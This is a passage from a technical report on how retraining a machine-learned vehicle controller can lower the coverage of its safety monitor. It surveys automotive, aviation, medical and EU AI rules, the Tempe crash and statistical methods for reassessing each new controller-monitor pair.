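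One way to keep p small is to make the monitor's task easier. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to tell pedestrians from cyclists. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several conventional guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might serve in dense traffic, while a motorway guard could use cameras and simple image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed. A detector would recognise the conditions and select the guard. They think this detector might not need machine learning, but it would need assurance too. If five guards and the detector each had a p of 10⁻³, the chance that at least one of them has a fault could be as high as 6 × 10⁻³, and the guards would not reduce the risk from any hazard that none of them covers.

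A learned guard can still contribute to the limit if a conventional guard backs it up. Engineers would then treat the ML component and the learned guard as one unit, with f as the rate at which hazards get past both. A good learned guard lowers f, while p describes only the conventional guard. Because the learned guard's coverage depends on the component, engineers would have to measure f on the two together, and again whenever they retrained either.

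## What standards and regulators require when a component changes

A manufacturer that retrains a component usually has to work out what the change affects and repeat any safety work that no longer applies. The main standards and laws for cars, aircraft and medical devices impose some form of this duty, but they have no general requirement to measure a monitor's coverage again. Whether anyone notices a fall in coverage depends on which changes require a new assessment and on whether assessors examine the component alone, the component with its monitor, or the whole machine.

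The update from C2 to C5 in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation is a good test case because, at the default traffic level, the safety monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, which cancelled out the controller's improvement.

### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards that fall below A are classed as QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

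Engineers can divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower level. A level-D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. The last option suits a doer/checker design, because the monitor takes level D and the ML component needs only QM.

The standard allows the split only if each element can meet the original requirement on its own and the two are sufficiently independent. If the requirement is that the car must not hit anything ahead, the lidar monitor in the experiment does not qualify, because it missed many crashes. Engineers could write a narrower requirement, that the car must brake when the lidar reports an obstacle within the safe distance. The monitor could meet this requirement and still let the car hit a van that the lidar did not report. The engineers would then need a separate argument for every hazard outside the narrower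 requirement.

ISO 26262 defines dependent failures as failures whose joint probability differs from the product of their separate probabilities. The covariance in Popov and Strigini's formula expresses the same idea. To show independence, however, engineers check whether a failure in one element could spread to the other, or whether a single cause, such as a power cut or a shared design mistake, could disable both. A controller and a monitor could pass this analysis and still tend to fail in the same scenes. Retraining can increase this overlap without creating a new shared cause, so repeating the analysis could give the same result.

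For hardware, the standard gives typical values of diagnostic coverage (60%, 90% or 99%) for mechanisms such as memory checks, a figure that resembles coverage. It assigns each value to the mechanism, as premise 2 assumes. This is reasonable for random hardware faults, as in Popov and Strigini's radiation example. The standard has no equivalent figure for mistakes in software. And a network that misses a pedestrian may not be malfunctioning in the standard's sense, since it may be doing what it learned to do.

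A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that come from the limits of a sensor or an algorithm. Its validation concerns how the complete function behaves on the road. A manufacturer that repeated this validation in full with C5 might have seen that the accident rate had not improved. ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis for each change, but an analysis that only listed modified files would have shown new weights in the controller and no change to the monitor.

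### Elements developed out of context

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. Under ISO 26262, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to requirements based on them. The company that installs the part must check these assumptions. If one is false, the company must change the part, change the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

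For a monitor, this works much like an assume–guarantee contract. A supplier can easily list the braking delay, the position of the lidar and the top speed, and none of these depends directly on the controller's weights. A monitor with partial coverage needs a more awkward assumption about the controller's mix of hazards. In the invented example with two types of hazard, coverage was 87.5% only because nine in ten of the controller's hazards lay straight ahead. The supplier would have to state that proportion, and the carmaker would have to recount both types of hazard for every retrained controller.

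### The factory brake in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an independent monitor, Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency brake. But the factory system was off whenever Uber's system was driving, according to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

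The investigators give two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so one system could have misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake. Volvo had designed the brake for a car with a human driver, where neither problem arises, so in ISO 26262's terms, two assumptions about the context had become false.

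Uber had also restricted emergency braking by its own system, for a different reason, and accounts of the crash often confuse the two decisions. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so when the system detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking by one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. In this crash, it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the operator as the last safeguard, and the operator had been looking at a mobile phone.

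Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory brake on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. An engineer who estimated the brake's coverage from these simulations would have put it at 85%, but it was zero in Uber's cars because the brake was off during automated driving. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo so that the brake could stay on.

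Checking the assumptions was enough to find both conflicts, and Uber had evidently found them. The company resolved them by removing the monitor and leaving its job to a person. The investigators criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk. The out-of-context method can therefore expose a mismatch, but somebody still has to replace the lost protection.

The crash is weaker evidence about retraining, because Uber had installed an entire driving system, a far more visible change than new weights. Even if Volvo's automatic emergency braking had been left on, nobody could have assumed that it would work as well with the new system, because Volvo had designed it around the mistakes of human drivers, which differ from those a computer makes.

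### Standards written with machine learning in mind

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers have to build an assurance argument for the AI system, covering its requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. If they retrain the model, they have to review that argument.

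Most of the document concerns the AI system itself, and C5 would have met a target for its own hazard rate more easily than C2 did. The maker would have had reason to stop the update only if the controller's requirements reflected the monitor's weaknesses, for example by setting a separate limit on hazards that develop from the side.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. Its third edition appeared in 2023. The standard requires the maker to write a safety case for the complete product and, after any change, including retraining, to review every part of the case that the change affects. The maker also has to define safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

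If the safety case for the simulated car had claimed that the monitor prevents at least 70% of crashes, an indicator for that claim would have shown the fall to 57%, as long as the maker measured it with C5. But UL 4600 leaves most targets and methods to the maker, so an independent assessor would have to notice if the claim had no indicator.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned robots, supports this emphasis on the complete product. It describes how individually verified components can fail to form a trustworthy system because their assumptions are incompatible, and it warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a "material change". Carmakers and regulators still have to decide whether routine retraining is a material change.

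### UN rules on software updates

In much of the world, including Europe and Japan, a vehicle type needs official approval before the maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs later software updates. Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The definitions, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, describe software as digital data and instructions. Weights are data, so new weights are a software update even if the code doesn't change.

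Approval authorities mainly assess how the manufacturer manages updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based. Manufacturers submit their management systems, and the agency interviews the people involved. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

The manufacturer's process must identify how the updated system depends on other systems and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer also keeps a record of each update. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, summarises the record's contents, the last of which is confirmation that the update has undergone "adequate verification and validation".

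These duties could expose a fall in coverage, but only if the manufacturer already suspects that one is possible. An engineer who understood that coverage depends on both the component and its monitor would list the monitor among the systems that new weights affect, and would conclude that its old test results no longer apply. An engineer who believed premise 3 could record in good faith that the old results still apply, and both records would look complete to an auditor.

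An amendment to the regulation requires a software identification number for updates to vehicles already on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of regulatory papers. The number relates to software covered by a type approval. Together with the manufacturer's version records, it could help investigators tell which controller was driving in an accident, and so compare accident rates before and after an update.

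### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

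Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The global technical regulation needs a further step in each country. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national rules, or to give reasons if it cannot.

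Under both versions, the manufacturer must present a safety case for the automated driving system, operate a safety management system and monitor its vehicles after release. UN News (2026) adds that auditors check the management system throughout the product's life, and that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with rules that state explicit performance figures. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative similarly said that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests.

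The safety case covers the whole driving system, so it would normally include both a controller and its monitor. This favours assessing them together, at least for the first version. But because there are no fixed tests, a manufacturer could support the case with separate figures for the controller's hazard rate and the monitor's coverage, and the assessors would have to recognise the weakness in multiplying them.

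Monitoring on the road provides a second chance to detect a fall in coverage, but it is slow. A fleet would need around 470 accidents with each version to distinguish the average 13% rise in accidents between C2 and C5 clearly from chance.

Regulators therefore also want to use near misses and other early signs of danger. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of such indicators based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time.

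Early signs of this kind could mislead a maker who retrains a monitored controller. Most of C2's hazards ended with the monitor stopping the car, so a count of near misses would have included many of them. With C5, the monitor prevented far fewer accidents this way, so the count would probably have fallen even though the accident rate did not. A maker would need to record near misses together with the monitor's response and the accidents it failed to prevent.

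How to handle updates is on the agenda for the next phase of the UN work. The group responsible is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver proposals. Three of the papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises bear on separate assessment:

- The Netherlands proposed certifying how a company manages its AI, including data, testing and change control. One stated aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update.
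- Britain and its certification agency examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system as a separate technical unit, as makers of tyres and lamps do. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for each vehicle type, but the paper notes that the requirements are hard to split, and suggests validating the system in vehicles.
- Japan wants the group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they reach their decisions.

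The British idea would separate the driving system from the car. This would separate the controller from its monitor only when the monitor is part of the car, as Volvo's factory brake was in Tempe. In that case, validation in the actual vehicle would be essential. The Dutch idea could work if the company's own process included joint tests after each update, since regulators can waive repeated approval and still require repeated tests.

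The United States leaves more to manufacturers, which certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, advanced testing methods and improvements after deployment.

### Aircraft

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for run-time assurance, the aviation term for surrounding a complex function with monitors and backups. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The design resembles Simplex, with a simple recovery function as the backup. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but can accept less evidence for the complex function.

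This practice comes closest to endorsing separate assessment, which is sound if the protective parts have a guarantee that holds whatever the controller does. It is dangerous to apply the same reasoning to a monitor that catches most hazards but not all. C2 and C5 both ran with such a monitor, and a developer who had assured only the monitor, the brake and the switch would have seen no difference between the two.

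Evidence about the network still matters when the monitor cannot cover every hazard. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) combined run-time monitoring with statistical analysis of a system in which a neural network uses a camera to guide an unmanned aircraft down the middle of a runway. They aimed the work at the assurance objectives in guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

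EASA issued the second version of that guidance in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a documented process for showing that the data, training and finished model are fit for purpose. In November 2025, EASA took the first formal step towards turning the guidance into regulatory material by publishing proposal NPA 2025-07. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which they had not published when EASA made its proposal. Their drafts concentrate on models that developers train before release and then freeze.

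A frozen model cannot change in flight, but the developer can still replace it. EU aviation rules treat a change to an approved design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs closer scrutiny. Approved design organisations can classify changes themselves under agreed procedures.

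C5 shows the difficulty with this test. A developer who looked only at the network would see a marked improvement in reliability and might treat the monitor as unaffected. The aircraft's safety assessment covers combinations of failures, so it should reveal a fall in the monitor's coverage. But the developer could carry the old coverage figure into the next version of that assessment without measuring it again.

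### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an approved or cleared medical device must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the maker to describe future changes in the original submission, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

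The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life was still a draft when Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed the field. Under the final guidance, a plan has three parts:

- A description of the modifications states what may change, such as retraining a model on scans from additional machines.
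- A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve before release.
- An impact assessment compares the device with and without the changes and weighs their benefits and risks, both individually and together.

Suppose an insulin pump uses a learned model to choose the dose and a separate monitor to stop the pump when the patient's blood sugar drops quickly. Retraining the model halves the number of dangerous doses, but more of the remaining ones cause a slow overnight drop that the monitor detects too late. The new version passes if the protocol tests only the model's doses, but testing the complete pump with the monitor active can reveal the problem before any patient receives the update.

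The guidance favours the second kind of test, because the impact assessment should cover how a change to the AI affects the rest of the device. Whether the test is large enough to reveal a rare failure depends on the plan. These plans are relevant to the dispute over separate assessment because they remove the repeated application but keep the repeated testing. A maker can agree on a joint test with the regulator once, then run it after every retraining.

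Researchers have given little attention to keeping such evidence up to date. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's behaviour remains valid over time.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The company needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change to a system already on the market is substantial if the company did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

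The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the company determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act does not set out a testing protocol in the same detail.

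An unplanned update like the one from C2 to C5 could count as substantial, because the Act requires companies to keep the remaining risk acceptable, and a fall in coverage can raise that risk. The company would learn whether coverage had fallen only by testing the controller and monitor together. The rule is therefore partly circular, because a new assessment is due if the change affects compliance, but the company may need to do much of that assessment to know whether it does. The aviation rule on minor changes has the same weakness. Planning the update in advance would avoid the new conformity assessment, but it would help safety only if the plan included joint tests.

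The EU AI Act covers medical devices directly but affects cars and aircraft mostly through those sectors' own rules. Its duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

### Comparison

| Rules | What assessors examine | What retraining triggers | Would a fall in coverage be noticed? |
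|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety requirements and the elements that meet them | Impact analysis | Unlikely without the road-level validation in ISO 21448 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly the AI system | Review of its assurance argument | Only if its requirements reflect the monitor's weaknesses |
| UL 4600 | The complete product | Review of the affected safety case | Yes, if an indicator tracks coverage |
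| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's update process | Check of effects on approval, with a record | Only if the manufacturer looks for it |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | The whole driving system and its safety management | Details still under discussion | Probably, if the maker repeats tests of the whole system |
| ASTM F3269 | Monitor, switch and recovery function | No reassessment of these parts if their guarantee holds for any controller | No, but a valid guarantee rules it out |
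| EASA guidance and EU design rules | The AI system and the aircraft | Classification as a minor or major change | Only if the developer measures the pair again |
| FDA change control plan | The device and its planned changes | The tests in the plan | Yes, if they use the complete device and enough cases |
| EU AI Act | The AI system | New assessment after a substantial modification | Only if the company tests for it |

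## What a full reassessment at every change involves

A maker that cannot reuse an old coverage figure has to assess each new controller together with its monitor. Terrosi and colleagues call for this at every change of the ML component, but they do not lay out a full procedure. Their test method, combined with later work on logs, statistics and safety cases, suggests this order:

1. Freeze the controller and the monitor, and record exactly which versions make up the pair.
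2. Run the same scenarios with the monitor off and on.
3. Sort the remaining hazards by type and look for new ones.
4. Recheck the monitor's thresholds and any sensors the two parts share.
5. Let the car drive freely with the monitor on, so that accidents caused by false alarms appear.
6. Estimate the accident rate and its uncertainty.
7. Revise the safety case.
8. Release the new version in stages.

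### Testing the new pair

Test results apply only to the network and monitor that were tested together, so the maker has to record more than the network's weights. The monitor's code, thresholds, sensor calibration and processor all affect whether the monitor brakes in time. Zheng and colleagues want the contracts between parts to have version numbers too, and to change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

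Freezing a version is harder when another company supplies the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on a supplier's language model, which may change without notice. A carmaker that bought its driving model from a supplier could have the same problem. If the supplier changed the model halfway through the tests, the results would come from two different pairs of model and monitor.

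The testers run every scenario four times, with the monitor off and on for both the old and the new controller. The 2022 experiment took 24,000 runs, because it tested five controllers in 2,400 scenarios with the monitor off and on. A maker can reuse the old controller's runs if neither the simulator nor the scenarios have changed.

Suppose the old pair of component and monitor crashes in 40 of 10,000 scenarios and the new pair in 36. The new pair might avoid 16 of the old crashes but crash in 12 scenarios where the old pair did not. When outcomes differ in 28 scenarios, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the totals by about five, so a drop of four is too small to show an improvement. The engineers also have 12 new crashes to explain, which they would not have found by comparing the totals.

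They then sort the hazards, including those the monitor caught, by type and severity. Terrosi and colleagues suggest recording severity because hitting a fence at 10 km/h is much less serious than hitting a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. A hazard that fits none of the existing types needs the most attention, since the earlier assessment contains no evidence of how the monitor handles it.

The monitor's thresholds may also need to change, because engineers chose them to balance missed hazards against false alarms with the old controller. If the new controller passes closer to parked cars, the same braking distance may cause many more needless stops. But adjusting the threshold creates another new pair of controller and monitor, so the testers have to go back to the second step. They must also go back if they find that the retrained controller now uses the monitor's lidar and decide to separate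 the two.

### Replays, free driving and road logs

Replays like those of 2022 show whether the monitor would have prevented a particular crash, but not whether it would have caused one. The testers therefore also need runs in which the monitor can brake at any time and simulated drivers react to the car.

The free runs measure the accident rate, and the replays help engineers understand it. Suppose the controller alone crashes 20 times per million kilometres and the monitor's coverage in the replays is 90%, which leaves two crashes. If the free runs produce three per million kilometres, the monitor's other interventions have added one on balance. Some false alarms will have caused collisions, and others will have delayed the car so that it happened to avoid a hazard.

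Engineers can't repeat a real road trip exactly, but they can use a log instead, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Each time the monitor decides whether to allow the controller's plan or intervene, the car records the decision, the software version, the driving conditions and the data the monitor used. If the monitor allowed the plan and nothing else intervened, later events show whether it was right. If the monitor braked, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, since a safe stop does not prove that the car needed to stop. The reconstruction depends on a model of how the car and surrounding traffic would have moved, so it may be wrong.

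In the worked example, the log contains 50,000 decisions by one software version in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. The monitor was right 99.992% of the time, but that figure is almost useless for judging coverage, which was 90% if 20 of the decisions called for braking and 50% if only four did.

Many logs are less detailed. An assessor might know that the monitor failed four times but not how many of those failures were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log that omits the software version would be worse still, because it would mix the old pair's record with the new pair's.

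### A hundred months of driving

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day logs about 300,000 hours a month. By the 3/r rule, the fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without an accident to show an accident rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would take 100 months. If the maker releases a new version every month, an accident-free month supports a claim of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour for that version, a hundred times the target. Finishing the test within a month would take 100,000 cars.

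A car that meets the target may also fail the test. At a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of accidents in 30 million hours is three, and the chance of having none is only 5%. Even a car ten times safer has a 26% chance of at least one accident. A single accident lengthens the test to about 47 million hours, or 13 years for this fleet. With three accidents in 30 million hours, the best estimate would equal the target, but the 95% upper limit would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁷.

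Evidence from before the road test can reduce the driving required. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) compare two calculations of the miles needed to show that a car matches the average American driver's rate of fatal accidents. An ordinary test requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs only 69 million. At 30 miles an hour, that is still nearly eight months of driving for the example fleet, and the assessor must first justify the 90%. Bishop and colleagues add that a safety monitor does not reduce the driving required, since nobody can estimate its effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects.

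### Simulated hours

Simulation removes the shortage of cars. Ten thousand copies of a simulator running in real time would cover 30 million hours in 125 days, and 100,000 copies in less than two weeks. The maker would then have to show that accidents in the simulator occur about as often as they would on the road.

For a monitored car, the simulator has to reproduce the sensors of both the controller and the monitor. An error in the simulated camera images may change which hazards the controller causes, and an error in the simulated lidar may change which of those hazards the monitor catches. Terrosi and colleagues had to simplify their simulated lidar because reproducing the real device took too much computing power. A simplification that applies equally to every version matters less when testers compare two controllers, but it may still favour one of them if they cause different hazards.

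A simulator can also leave something out entirely. If spray from lorries blinds the lidar and causes one accident per million hours, a simulator without spray will never produce that accident. The system could then complete thirty million simulated hours without an accident even if its true accident rate were ten times the target. More simulation won't reveal what is missing, so the maker needs real driving to find it.

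### Oversampling rare hazards

Much of normal driving is uneventful, so testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations and correcting for their real frequency afterwards. If situations of type i arise tᵢ times per hour and the pair has an accident in a fraction aᵢ of them, then

accident rate = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₙaₙ.

Suppose a motorcycle cuts in sharply once every 10,000 hours of driving. The fleet would have to drive 30 million hours to meet 3,000 such motorcycles, but testers can simulate them in 3,000 short runs. If no run ends in a crash, the testers can say with 95% confidence that a vehicle using the component and its monitor crashes in at most one in 1,000 of these encounters. Such encounters then contribute at most 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour.

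That uses the whole target for one type of situation. With 50 similar types, the limits would add up to 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the testers would need many more runs of each. Three thousand variations on the same few motorcycles would also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how much confidence an assessor can claim when test results may be linked in this way.

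Testers can avoid estimating the frequencies exactly by making the test harder than normal use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives two conditions that ensure the failure rate in the test is at least as high as in service. Testers must keep the mix of situations within each type the same as in operation, and they may increase the share only of types in which the system fails more often.

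In a monitored car, the types of situation that are hard for the controller may not be the ones that are hard for the controller and monitor together. In the earlier invented example, version 1 met 1,000 situations of type A (obstacles straight ahead) and 1,000 of type B (hazards from the side) per million hours. It caused 90 hazards in type A and 10 in type B, of which 4.5 and 8 became accidents despite the monitor. A tester who wanted a hard test for this controller might use 1,500 situations of type A and 500 of type B. Hazards would rise from 100 to 140, but accidents would fall from 12.5 to 10.75, so the test would underestimate the accident rate even though it looked more demanding.

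Retraining can also change how often each type of situation arises, so testers have to estimate tᵢ again as well as aᵢ.

### Carrying evidence over from the old version

A maker whose system has driven safely for years will want to count some of that experience towards the new version. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues call this too strict, because small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do. They agree, though, that it is hard to say how much weaker the evidence becomes after a change.

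Bayesian inference can combine old and new evidence. An assessor describes their beliefs before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with each result. A full prior for a controller and a monitor would have to describe how their failures are linked. Popov warns in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* that priors for systems with several components involve many counterintuitive dependencies of this kind. Treating the pair as one system avoids that problem, but the assessor still has to choose a prior for the pair.

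Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is below one in 1,000". Of the many priors that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the tests, so the result does not depend on details the assessor made up.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to an old system and a replacement that engineers think is better. Arguments that compare a new system with an old one are common. A simplified American approval route for medical devices requires the new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before.

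In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p on each demand, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Nothing rules out that the new system, if it is worse, fails every time. Its expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this comes to about 0.10. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so the old system's good record has little effect on the result.

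Tests of the new system soon rule out the most extreme possibilities. The next table gives worst-case limits on the new system's expected failure probability, assuming the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001.

| Demands the new system has handled without failure | 90% confident it is no worse | Certain it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
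| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

After a modest test, the assessor can claim almost as much for the new system as for the old one, but further successes add nothing. The assessor gave no reason to think that the old system was better than 0.001, and a system that is "no worse" may be exactly as bad. A maker who wanted to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour in this way would need strong evidence that the old pair had already reached it. A fleet that changes its controller every month never collects that evidence for any version.

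An assessor who can describe the old system's reliability in more detail can get below this floor. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000 successful tests to claim a failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. An ordinary test at 99% confidence would need 175,000. But an assessor who is only 90% confident of this needs 100,000 tests to claim about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 40,000 in an ordinary test. Old evidence therefore does not always shorten the new test, although the comparison is loose because the conservative method limits an average and the ordinary test gives a confidence limit.

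Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even if the assessor is sure that the new system is no worse. With one distribution from their examples, the old system's average failure probability is about 0.001. After 100,000 successes, using that distribution as the prior gives an expected failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the new system, while the conservative limit is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times higher.

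A poor system would probably have failed during so many tests, so the shortcut makes the assessor much more confident that the system is excellent. But the old system may have been poor and the new one mediocre. The new one would then be an improvement, as the assessor believes. It could pass the tests and still fail more often than the shortcut implies.

### A better component in a worse pair

The confidence c in these formulas must refer to the complete system. Littlewood and colleagues mention that replacing a component with a more reliable one can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. With a partial monitor, this can happen even when the specification is correct. An engineer who compared C2 with C5 at the four traffic levels could have been nearly certain that C5 caused fewer hazards. Using that certainty as c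 for the monitored car would have based the calculation on a false belief, because the car's measured accident rate rose at every level.

Salako and colleagues describe a change that does justify high confidence. If engineers leave a system as it is and add an independent monitor, every demand that defeats the new system would also have defeated the old one. Write U for the set of demands on which each version fails dangerously:

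U(new) ⊆ U(old), so P(failure of new) ≤ P(failure of old).

Some doubt remains because a monitor can itself do harm. After the controller behind an existing monitor is retrained, the new pair may fail on demands that the old pair handled, and the maker has to look for those failures.

Littlewood and colleagues also consider the reverse of their problem, in which the software stays the same and its environment changes. Their example is the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Similarly, retraining a controller leaves its monitor's software unchanged but changes the monitor's environment, which includes the controller. The claim that the new environment is no harder needs evidence. The controller's lower hazard rate is evidence that it will need the monitor less often, but does not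 show whether the situations that require the monitor will be harder to handle.

Paired tests with the monitor on can provide some of that evidence, as can a search of many relevant scenarios that finds no new failures. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical case in which an assessor had given c a numerical value. For ordinary bug fixes, which improve matters more often than not, they suggest that 0.5 would be a cautious value. By the simple formula, c = 0.5 allows an expected failure probability of about one half before testing, so most of the evidence for a lower probability has to come from the tests.

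### Releasing a version in stages

Manufacturers commonly put a new system on a few vehicles first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence this can provide. They ask how likely the fleet is to have no accident over a limited period ahead. A claim about that likelihood takes far less evidence to support than one about the long-run accident rate.

Let P be the assessor's confidence before release that the new version has no fault that could ever cause an accident. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it nevertheless gets through the first T hours without an accident. It then gets through T hours and a further kT hours with probability x^(k+1). Once T hours have passed safely, the chance of a further kT safe hours is

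[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7 and the result is 94%. To reach 95%, P has to be 0.92, and each safe hour then justifies five more hours.

The example fleet could use this rule to release a version within a month:

| Days | Cars with the new version | Hours driven in this stage | Safe hours before it |
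|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 11–15 | 600 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| 16–30 | 1,000 | 150,000 | 36,000 |

The first stage depends entirely on the confidence the maker had before release. Each later stage lasts at most five times as many car-hours as all the safe driving before it. By the end of the month, the version has driven 186,000 hours safely. Under the 3/r rule, this supports a claim that the accident rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still 160 times the target.

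Stages limit the damage from a bad version, because the maker can withdraw it after the first accident. They do not prevent that accident, and other people on the road share the risk. A single accident also invalidates the argument, because P is the confidence that the version will never cause one.

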